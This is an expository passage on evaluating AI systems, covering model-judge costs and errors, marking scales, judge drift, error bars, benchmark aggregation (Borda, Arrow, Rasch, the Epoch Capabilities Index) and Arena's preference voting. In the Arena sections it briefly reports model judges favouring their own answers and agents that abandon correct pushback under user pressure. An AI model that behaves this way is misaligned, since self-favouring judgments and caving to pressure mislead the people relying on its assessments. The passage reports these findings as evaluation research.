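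Testing a model judge can take a lot of human work, even when the judge is cheap to run. GPT-5.5 can judge a recording for about 40 cents. Writing the instructions and making the 850 recordings took 3,400 hours, and reviews brought the total to 6,077.5 hours, or a little over 7 hours per recording. The reviewers kept only 523 recordings as examples of good work because they couldn't resolve their doubts about the other 327.

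The table below gives results for three judges on the harder recordings. The last column, calculated from their error rates, shows the pass rate each judge would report for a system that really succeeds half the time.

| Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work rejected | Average accuracy | Reported pass rate when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools for inspecting the recording | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 41% |
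| Claude Opus 4.7, with such tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, without tools | 95.2% | 43.9% | 69.5% | 76% |

The same system could score 41 or 76 percent depending on the judge, even if it never tries to cheat. GPT-5.5 is more accurate on average, but Claude's figure is the closest to the truth because Claude's two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. If one system truly succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, the expected measured gap is 10 × (0.718 + 0.900 − 1), or about 6 points, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and about 4 with Qwen. This assumes a judge makes errors at the same rates for both systems. The effect would be smaller on ordinary work, since these recordings are difficult by design. On the easier ones, GPT-5.5's average accuracy was 92.6 percent.

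A company testing its own product can manage with fewer labeled examples. *AI Evals* recommends having an expert label 100 to 200 for each type of failure that a model judge has to detect. Some are for improving the judge's instructions, and a separate set, ideally with 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad answers, is for a final test. If a judge catches 80 percent of 40 bad answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a test of this size can identify a poor judge but can't show which of two fairly good ones is better.

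Checking the rubric doesn't replace this step. OfficeTown's experts reviewed the tasks and criteria, but GPT-5.5 marked the answers. Wei and colleagues state that the expert review doesn't establish whether GPT-5.5's marks agree with those of human graders.

### Pass or fail, or a wider scale

The evaluator also has to decide which marks a judge may give. *AI Evals* recommends pass or fail over a scale from 1 to 5. People disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and they often choose the middle to avoid a difficult decision. With pass or fail, they have to decide what counts as a failure. An evaluator who wants to track gradual progress can split a quality into several pass-or-fail checks. For example, the judge can check whether each of five expected facts appears instead of marking factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

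*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research agents, provides some support. When each criterion could only be marked as met or not met, macro-F1 agreement between model judges and people was 0.72–0.76. With a third option for partial credit, it fell to 0.53–0.57. Part of this drop is expected, because three options give judges more ways to disagree than two.

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how good or bad an answer is. A travel plan that exceeds the budget by one euro fails along with one that exceeds it by 500, and an adequate plan passes along with an excellent one. *AI Evals* argues that a 1-to-5 scale needs a larger sample than a pass-or-fail score does to detect a difference between systems. That is true if the extra levels mostly add noise, but if judges use them consistently, the added detail can make a smaller sample enough.

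Experiments with wider scales have had mixed results. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models mark 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' average marks agreed best with the models' on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. But the judges could use fractions on every scale, so the result doesn't show that fewer levels are better. The experiment also didn't include pass-or-fail marking. On open-ended requests, some models marked the same answers differently when only the scale changed, so an evaluator can't safely convert a 4 out of 5 into an 8 out of 10.

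*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared scales with different numbers of levels. For qualities such as coherence, five levels were modestly more reliable than three, and seven were not consistently more reliable than five. Together, these results favour pass or fail for a specific claim that a judge can check, and about five levels for a quality that comes in degrees.

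### When the judge changes

Even a well-tested judge gives comparable marks over time only if it stays the same. When a score rises from 90 to 92 percent, as in Huyen's example, the evaluator can check whether the judge has changed by having the current judge re-mark a saved set of old answers. If their marks shift by more than the judge's normal variation, the judge has changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turned this idea into a continuous check that uses old answers with fixed human marks. In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The check detected the changed judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. The new judge was more lenient by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check has to account for repeated testing, because an ordinary significance test run after every new mark raised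 a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Changing the judge can distort scores in worse ways than shifting their average. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models mark the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave higher marks than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and recalibrating the marks could correct most of that shift.

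Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same mark. If an evaluator had selected the top 30 percent, 59 percent of that selection would have differed from version 3.1's. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading them might not have noticed the problem. Recalibration can't restore distinctions that the judge no longer makes. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial judgments on a fixed set of proposals before relying on a new version.

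Good agreement with people doesn't make two judges interchangeable either. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, used Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench answers. Gemma's agreement with physicians was 0.698, slightly higher than physicians' agreement with one another (0.672), so it met the same standard as GPT-4.1. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on general ones. Adding a constant to the scores can't correct both differences, so an evaluator who switches judges has to mark the old answers again before comparing them with new ones.

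## Combining scores into a ranking

Huyen's second premise is that ranking systems is easy once they have scores. With one test and one metric, the calculation is trivial. If system A solves 400 of 500 programming tasks and system B solves 380, A ranks first with 80 percent to B's 76 percent.

A's lead may be luck, though. Another 500 tasks of the same kind might suit B better, and on a second run A might fail some tasks it solved the first time. The two percentages don't show how much of the four-point gap is due to chance.

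### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the role of chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a score on such a sample and the score on the whole supply. For a pass-or-fail test it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For A, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so A's score is 80 percent, give or take about 3.5 points.

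A and B were tested on the same 500 tasks. If they had been tested on separate sets of 500, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 5.1 points, and A's four-point lead could easily be due to chance. When a shared set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one system's result from the other's on each task, then calculating the standard error of those differences.

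Suppose both systems solve 360 of the tasks, neither solves 80, only A solves 40, and only B solves 20. The difference is zero on 440 tasks, so the margin of error on A's lead falls to 3.0 points. A's 4-point lead, which looked inconclusive before, is now larger than chance would normally explain.

This method can also show that a test is far too small. In the earlier Lisbon travel plan example, the two models' averages over five requests differed by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points.

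Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of three points. At FrontierCode's rate of 40 expert hours per task, that would take 40,000 hours. It takes less work to gain precision by having each system answer every question several times and averaging the results. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers per question can't remove the random error that comes from which questions the test includes.

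Luck in which questions a test includes matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond them. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population.

The usual formula also works badly on small tests. If a system solves all 20 tasks, p(1 − p) is zero, and so is the margin of error, even though 20 successes don't prove that the system never fails. In simulations from *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time at 100 tasks. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives a range of 84 to 100 percent for 20 successes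 out of 20.

Scores have larger errors when the tasks resemble each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates, so that problems from one template differ only in details. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one selection to another. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score only about half the time. Given Qiu's estimate of how similar results within a template are, those 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

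SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from only 12 projects, has a milder version of the problem. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

### Test settings

Error bars show how much a score would be likely to vary if the evaluator repeated the test under the same conditions. Changing the conditions can shift the score by more than this. A clearer prompt may prevent a model from losing marks for the format of its answer, and a model that can run Python can check its arithmetic. The token budget limits how long a model can work on a task, and extra attempts give it more chances to succeed.

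In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects for the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
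| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Even so, the budget clearly mattered far more on some tests than on others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving relatively early, while most of the newer ones kept improving as the budget grew. Testing with a small budget can therefore understate the gap between an old model and a new one.

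Repeated submissions also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so these gains are larger than the benefit to a user who sees only one answer.

An evaluator who tests every system under the same settings can rank them, although the ranking may hold only for those settings. Rankings that combine published scores are riskier. Epoch AI ran one test 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, which differed from a published result. It attributed the gap to settings but couldn't tell which one was responsible, because publishers often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

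### Several tests at once

Few people choose an AI system based on a single test. Suppose A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tests and B scores 70, 65 and 65. A has the higher mean, but B scores higher on two of the three tests.

A third method calculates the share of the other systems that a system beats on each test, then averages those shares across tests. With only A and B in the ranking, B leads by 0.67 to 0.33. The table shows the result of adding two more systems, C and D.

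| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Average share of other systems beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 0.78 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 0.67 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60.0 | 0.44 |
| D | 75 | 40 | 40 | 51.7 | 0.11 |

A now leads B, although neither system's scores have changed. On test 1, C and D score between A and B, so A beats three systems and B beats none. On the other two tests, A still loses to B but beats C and D.

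This problem is familiar from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Here the tests are the voters and the systems are the candidates. Ranking systems by the share of other systems they beat, averaged across tests, is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method from 1781.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can guarantee all four of these conditions: a consistent order whatever the votes, agreement with the voters when they are unanimous, no single voter who always decides, and an order between any two candidates that depends only on how voters rank those two. Ranking by the average share beaten violates the last condition, as the reversal of A and B shows. Ranking by tests won violates the first, because A can beat B on most tests, B beat C on most,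 and C beat A on most.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both flaws in real results. They ranked language models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by combining accuracy with efficiency measures such as speed and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this in 51 subjects, and in 44 subjects adding one model reversed the order of two others. They were searching for such cases, so the counts show that cycles and reversals are easy to find but don't measure how often an ordinary leaderboard has one.

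Arrow's theorem applies to every possible combination of votes, but real results often follow a pattern that rules out cycles. For instance, the models may line up from fastest to most accurate, with each measure favouring one point on the line and ranking models lower the farther they are from it. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that 1,426 of them followed this pattern in all 57 subjects.

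The mean avoids these flaws because it uses the size of each gap and not just the order. Adding C and D can't change A's mean or B's. But the mean counts a point on every test equally. A beats B by 20 points on test 1 and trails by 5 on each of the others, so if test 1 counted half as much as each of the other tests, A and B would tie. If it counted less than that, B would come first. Equal weights are also a choice, and the scores can't show whether they are right.

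Choosing which tests to include also sets their weights, since an omitted test has a weight of zero. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models by their average score on different selections from SuperGLUE's eight tasks. At least six different models could come first, depending on the selection.

A single test's ranking of AI systems may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how reliably a set of tasks ranks AI agents across different kinds of task. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine tests raised the estimated reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. So a varied set of tests is better evidence of general ability, even though the individual tests may rank different systems first.

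### The Rasch model

Average scores are misleading when systems take different tests, because a system that skips the hard ones gets a higher average. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams, accounts for this by estimating each task's difficulty along with each system's ability.

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty,

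where P is the probability that a system passes a task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. If a system's ability equals the task's difficulty, the log-odds are zero and it has a 50 percent chance. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73 percent, and if two units higher, 88 percent. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with a second system in place of the task.

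Suppose system X takes an easy test, system Y takes a hard one, and both score 73 percent. Assume all tasks within a test are equally difficult. These two scores can't show which system is better. But suppose a third system, Z, takes both tests and scores 88 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. Z's ability is then two units above the difficulty of the easy tasks and equal to that of the hard tasks, so the hard tasks are two units harder than the easy ones. X and Y are each one unit above the tasks they took, which means Y is two units more able than X. The model predicts that Y would score about 95 percent on the easy test.

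If every system takes the same tasks, the Rasch model ranks the systems in the same order as counting the tasks each one solved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, gives this property as one reason for the model's special status. The model also estimates each task's difficulty.

These estimates can differ from what people expect. NIST fitted a related statistical model to the results of 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had given it.

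More complex versions also give each task a slope, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A task with a steep slope better separates systems whose ability is near its difficulty, so it gets more weight. Two systems that solve the same number of tasks can then receive different ability estimates.

AI tests often provide too little data for such estimates. School exams have many students and relatively few questions, while AI tests usually have few systems and many questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions using data from six AI tests. Some traditional estimation methods didn't work on the largest tests. Faster methods did, but their rankings were sometimes unreliable when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities were unevenly spread.

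### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole tests. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

With a slope of 1, this is the Rasch formula rearranged to give P. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

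A test's slope determines how much a difference in capability changes the score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

The index covers 264 models and 59 tests, and most models have taken only some of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the existing scores, without filling the gaps or counting them as zero. Models that took several tests link those tests together, as Z did. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent,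 since scores near the extremes reveal little about a model's capability.

This works well only if scores are missing for reasons unrelated to the results. If a developer publishes only the results of tests on which its model did unusually well, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its *FAQ* and says it reduces the risk by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

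The central assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. On tests with more than 25 scores, their statistical model explained an average of 71 percent of the variation, though they had fitted it to the same scores. The remaining variation partly reflects specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A buyer who needs a coding model could therefore choose badly by picking the one with the highest ECI.

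The index also depends on decisions about the data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that when a model has several scores on a test under different settings, the index uses the highest, so a model tested under more settings has more chances of a high score. The index also corrects for known faults in tests. The original FrontierMath had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57 percent as full marks, and a raw score of 40 percent becomes about 70 percent.

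New results can shift a model's ECI even if its own scores stay the same, because they change the estimated difficulty of the tests it took. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new tests, on which few models have done well so far. As stronger models take those tests, the estimates of their difficulty should improve, and the capability estimates for models that took them earlier may change too. Epoch AI says such shifts are usually slight, and it publishes a 90 percent interval for each model except the two that fix the scale.

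### When ranking from scores is easy

Huyen's second premise is true when all systems take the same sound test under the same settings and their scores differ by more than the margin of error. In more complicated cases, it is still true of the calculation if "hard" means laborious. Ho and colleagues' program usually estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes within seconds.

Combining scores into a ranking is often hard in the sense that it is easy to get wrong. Someone has to decide how much each test should count, which systems to include, and whether a single number can describe them all. These decisions resemble the design work that Huyen places at the start of absolute scoring. Making them after the results are in adds a risk, because the evaluator can already see which system each choice would put first.

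## Collecting preferences

A preference is a judge's statement that one answer is better than another, or that the two tie. Users of AI systems can give one with a single click, but Huyen's third premise is that gathering preferences is one of the hard parts of comparative evaluation.

Part of the difficulty is that preferences are easy to misread. A preference doesn't show that the user is satisfied or that the winning answer is correct, since a user can prefer the clearer of two wrong answers. A tie may mean that both answers are good or that both are useless, and Arena's *AutoEval Scores* lists this ambiguity among the problems of learning from votes. A preference also doesn't show how much better the winning answer is, as we saw with the Lisbon travel plan.

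Huyen describes a case where voting makes little sense. A user asks a maths question because they don't know the answer, and the site shows two different answers and asks which one they prefer. The user can judge which explanation reads better, but that may have nothing to do with which answer is right.

A user's vote is better evidence of correctness if the user can check an answer more easily than they could have produced it. A user who asks for the solution to an equation and gets the answers 3 and 5 can substitute both numbers and see which one works. A tenant who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable has no such check. The two votes look identical in the data, although only the first is good evidence of correctness.

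### From a request to a published score

According to Arena's *How It Works*, the user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Users can also pick two named models to compare, but Arena doesn't count those votes in its public rankings.

Arena draws the models at random, typically giving each public model the same chance. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires every comparison to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20 percent of comparisons to be between two of them. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena publishes its score. If the votes came in before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

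Some votes now come from people who didn't ask for a comparison. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Users can skip the vote, and Arena discards the comparison if they do.

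The number of votes per model varies widely. In mid-November 2026, ifeng's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed Claude Opus 4.6 with 84,375 votes and a score of 1503, give or take 3 points. Gemini 4 Carbon had just entered in first place with a score of 1526, but with only 4,273 votes, its margin of error was 10 points either way. It led Gemini 4 Argon, in second place, by only 4 points, so it wasn't yet clear which of the two was better.

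### Free tasks that nobody controls

Comparison avoids much of the work an absolute test requires. Arena's users write the tasks for free, and they ask about things they actually want, so the tasks stay current. Nobody has to write a reference answer or a rubric.

Nobody checks the tasks before the models answer them. In *AI Engineering*, Huyen points out that "hello" and "hi" made up 180 of 33,000 Arena prompts released in 2023, only about half a percent. Almost any model can return a greeting, so a vote between two greetings gives very little information about the models.

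Arena now filters votes after collecting them. One filter keeps only a limited number of examples of the most common prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. Another uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to learn a model's identity, for instance by asking its name. These conversations account for less than 4 percent of votes. Arena also removes picture requests that users sent to text models by mistake, and votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

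Filtering removes bad prompts but doesn't make the rest difficult, so Arena publishes separate rankings for harder prompts. Its Hard category includes about a third of all prompts. Its Expert category, introduced in November 2025, includes only the 5.5 percent that require the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. Arena reports that these prompts separate the models more sharply.

Selecting so strictly leaves few votes. If 5.5 percent of a new model's votes come from expert prompts, its first 1,000 votes include only 55 from such prompts, and it needs about 18,000 votes in total to collect 1,000 from them. Someone also has to define "expert". People who build a fixed test have to make the same decision, but they do so before anyone has answered the questions.

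Companies that pay for preferences have more control over the data but still discard a lot of it. A rule of thumb in an older post on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, is that new projects collecting preferences to train models should expect to throw out about a third of the data. The post adds that a public ranking probably couldn't afford to control its votes perfectly.

### Costs and revenue

By June 2026, Arena had over 10 million visitors a month and had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although users who talk to a single model usually have nothing to vote on.

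Arena's voters are unpaid, but the company pays to generate the answers they read. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision* reports that Arena raised $100 million in 2025 and planned to spend it mainly on inference, the computing that produces a model's answers. In *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund contrasts Arena with companies such as Scale and Mercor, which pay contractors and people with doctorates to grade answers. Arena's users come partly for free access to unreleased models.

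Arena earns money by selling detailed analyses of its data to AI developers and other companies. Its annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Constantin (2026) adds in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

Some of these customers develop models that Arena ranks. According to Latent Space, Arena maintains that nobody can pay to add a model to its public leaderboard or remove one.

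Collecting preferences on this scale is therefore expensive, as Huyen's premise suggests, but most of the money goes to computing. A small company can't easily copy the arrangement, because it would have to attract voters and pay for two answers to every request.

### Ranking agents without votes

Arena doesn't use pairwise votes to rank agents. Each user gets one agent, whose main model the site picks at random. When it launched this leaderboard in June 2026, Arena measured five things:

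- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

Arena combines the five into a figure called net improvement, which it describes as how much better or worse a model performs than an average one. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 30.48 percent. The method resembles an A/B test more than comparative evaluation, because each user sees only one system.

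It also brings back the work of designing metrics. The original measure of corrections counted only what happened after a user complained, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge. In October, it replaced the measure of recovery from failed commands, which had ignored sessions without failures, and used a language model to determine which failures were the agent's fault.

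Running one agent per task is significantly cheaper than running two for a pairwise comparison. In August, Arena (2026) listed costs of $0.74 to $1.78 per task for several leading models. Users had set 160,480 tasks in one week before the June launch. At those prices, running one agent per task would have cost about $119,000 to $286,000 that week, and pairwise comparison would have cost twice as much.

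### What moves a vote besides quality

People tend to prefer longer answers. Huyen cites a 2023 study of creative writing in which Saito and colleagues found this bias in people and a much stronger one in model judges.

An answer's position also affects how people vote, though not always in the same direction. Huyen writes that people tend to favour the answer they see last. Arena found a bias toward the answer on the left, which most English speakers probably read first, in the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. The page layout or the reason for the user's visit may explain the difference. Either way, an evaluator has to measure this bias on the site where the votes come from.

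In the same comparisons, users were biased towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers in the conversation. They couldn't see the names, so perhaps those models' answers fitted better with what they had already read.

Formatting, flattery and confidence can also win votes. Headings and lists can make an answer look thorough, and a compliment on the question may please the user without improving the answer. Confidence is most likely to mislead users who don't already know the answer. Arena found that agents that sound firm when they push back against users rarely hold their position under further pressure.

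If the evaluator shows the models' answers in random order, a position bias helps each model equally often. Random order doesn't balance out a bias toward longer or more flattering answers, because some models consistently write such answers more than others.

### Style control

Arena's answer to this problem is style control, which Latent Space's *In the Arena* describes as an adjustment for human bias. It adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, the formula is

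log(P / (1 − P)) = score of A − score of B + w × (length of A − length of B),

where P is the probability that A's answer wins and w is the weight of length. A computer estimates w and all the scores together from the votes. It can do this because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If A beats B more often when A's answer happens to be the longer one, w comes out positive.

Suppose A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B, so the left side of the formula is 0.41. If A's answers are usually longer and length contributes 0.30, the difference between the scores is only 0.11. The adjusted scores predict that A would win about 53 percent of the time if the answers were equally long.

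Arena corrects for position and for the previous company in the same way, by adding a feature for each to the formula. These corrections are easy to defend because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better.

Length is harder to correct for, because style may be part of quality. An answer may be longer because it repeats itself or because it explains a step the user needed. If users prefer an answer for its explanation, the regression attributes part of that preference to length and leaves it out of the model's score. A single weight for a style feature can also be wrong for particular requests. Headings, for example, help in a summary of a lease but would be out of place in a condolence note.

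Arena has made a version of this objection. When it introduced a separate ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026, it argued that it is fine to reward style, since a chatbot has to communicate well, and that the danger is style that hides errors. Arena had earlier found that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 it made the unadjusted model the default for its search ranking while it studied the difference.

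Style-controlled scores estimate how the models would rank if their answers looked alike. The unadjusted ranking may be more useful to someone who will read the answers as the models write them.

### Pleasing answers and true ones

Some early evidence from language models suggests that a judge can prefer a wrong answer. Huyen cites Wu and Aji, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers that had factual errors and ran to about 100 words over correct answers of about 50 words. Both models are now old, and the result doesn't show that people would choose the same way.

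Arena's work on factual accuracy bears more directly on people. Arena took a random sample of comparisons, about 130,000 from ordinary chat and 40,000 from search, and split the answers into claims. AI agents with web search then estimated the probability that each claim was true, checking over 2 million in all. In ordinary chat, where an answer contained five claims on average, 87 percent of the claims were true. If errors were spread at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one error.

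Models' vote scores had only a weak positive correlation with their accuracy scores. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, most of the top models in the vote-based ranking lost points. OpenAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell.

This is good evidence that votes are a poor substitute for fact-checking. It doesn't show how often users chose the less accurate of two answers, because the correlation compares whole models. Votes can also differ from accuracy without the voters being wrong. For example, a model that declines to answer makes no false claims, but users have good reason to vote against it. Arena's combined ranking, which users have to switch on, gives accuracy a weight of 25 percent by default, so that a model can't come first if it is unhelpful or inaccurate.

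People seem to reward correctness more when they can see whether the work succeeded. For *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), users cast 2,201 votes on 12 agents that carried out tasks on a computer. Overall correctness influenced their choices most. When two agents completed about the same amount of the task, users preferred the one that interacted well and corrected its own mistakes. Their ranking was very different from those of fixed tests, but the users set more varied and less clearly worded tasks, so the difference needn't come from bias.

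### Crowds, panels, experts and models

An evaluator who can't attract enough volunteers can pay people or use a language model. These sources differ in price and in whose preferences they represent.

| Source of preferences | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer crowd | No pay, but computing for every answer | Voters choose themselves |
| Paid panel | Pay and recruitment for every participant | Members may lack the knowledge to judge |
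| Domain experts | Pay for scarce, skilled time | Few judges, who still disagree |
| Language model | About 2 to 5 cents per comparison with GPT-4 in 2024 | Favours its own answers |
| Model trained on votes | Many votes first, then little per comparison | Copies the voters' biases |

A panel can correct for who chooses to take part. Latent Space reports that a quarter of Arena's users develop software for a living. Suppose 70 percent of them prefer model A, but 45 percent of everyone else do. A then wins 51 percent of the votes. On a panel that is 5 percent developers, A would get 46 percent and lose. The developers' votes aren't wrong, and an evaluator choosing a coding assistant might want only theirs. But a panel balanced by age, sex or region wouldn't necessarily be balanced by occupation, so the evaluator has to know which differences between people matter.

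Experts are the obvious choice when ordinary users can't tell which answer is correct. OpenAI's GDPval, for instance, has professionals compare work from their own fields. But experts can disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did.

The most quoted figures on agreement, 85 percent between GPT-4 and people and 81 percent among people, come from a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues and are now dated. They also make agreement look stronger than it is, because with ties left out, two judges who chose at random would agree half the time. Measured from that 50 percent baseline, 85 percent is 70 percent of the way to perfect agreement, and 81 percent is 62 percent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges from nine providers and concluded that uncorrected agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell answers apart.

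Recent models still favor their own answers more than people do. Zheng and colleagues found that when each model was the judge, GPT-4's win rate rose by 10 percent and Claude-v1's by 25 percent. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people do. The two results are based on different measures, so they don't show that the bias has grown.

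Arena trained a judge specifically on votes from millions of comparisons, and it predicted people's preferences 8 to 10 percent more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. Arena then used it to rank models released after the judge's training data ended. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from real votes, and it took less than an hour to produce instead of the days needed with voters.

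That makes it an easy way to get early estimates, but the test measured only how well it imitates voters. If users favour long answers, a model trained on their votes should favour them too, and this shared bias will make its predictions look accurate. It also needs new votes as the models and people's expectations of them change.

### Careless votes and shared biases

Defenders of public voting often say that careless votes cancel out in a large sample. LMArena argued in 2025 that anonymous models, changing prompts and a changing set of users reduce bias and make the results statistically meaningful.

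The defence works for only some faults. Suppose 60 percent of attentive voters prefer model A to model B, but one vote in five is unrelated to quality.

| How the inattentive fifth votes | A's share of all votes | Margin of error, 100 votes | Margin of error, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58% | 10 points | 1 point |
| For the answer on the left, in random order | 58% | 10 points | 1 point |
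| For the longer answer, which is always B's | 48% | 10 points | 1 point |

In the first two cases, the inattentive votes split evenly between the models. This shrinks A's lead a little, so the evaluator needs over 50% more votes to detect it, but A still comes first with enough votes. Averaging removes this noise because the errors favor different models.

In the third case, every error favours B. With 100 votes, the result is too close to call. With 10,000, the evaluator can be confident that B wins more votes, but would be wrong to conclude that attentive voters prefer it.

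A filter for anomalous voters may catch people who vote at random, but it is unlikely to catch a bias that most voters share, because their voting looks normal. Style control can remove the effect of length only if the evaluator has thought to include length. Arena had to check claims for accuracy to discover that voters reward false ones. That check requires a standard of correctness, which is part of the work that comparison was supposed to save.

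## Computing a ranking from preferences

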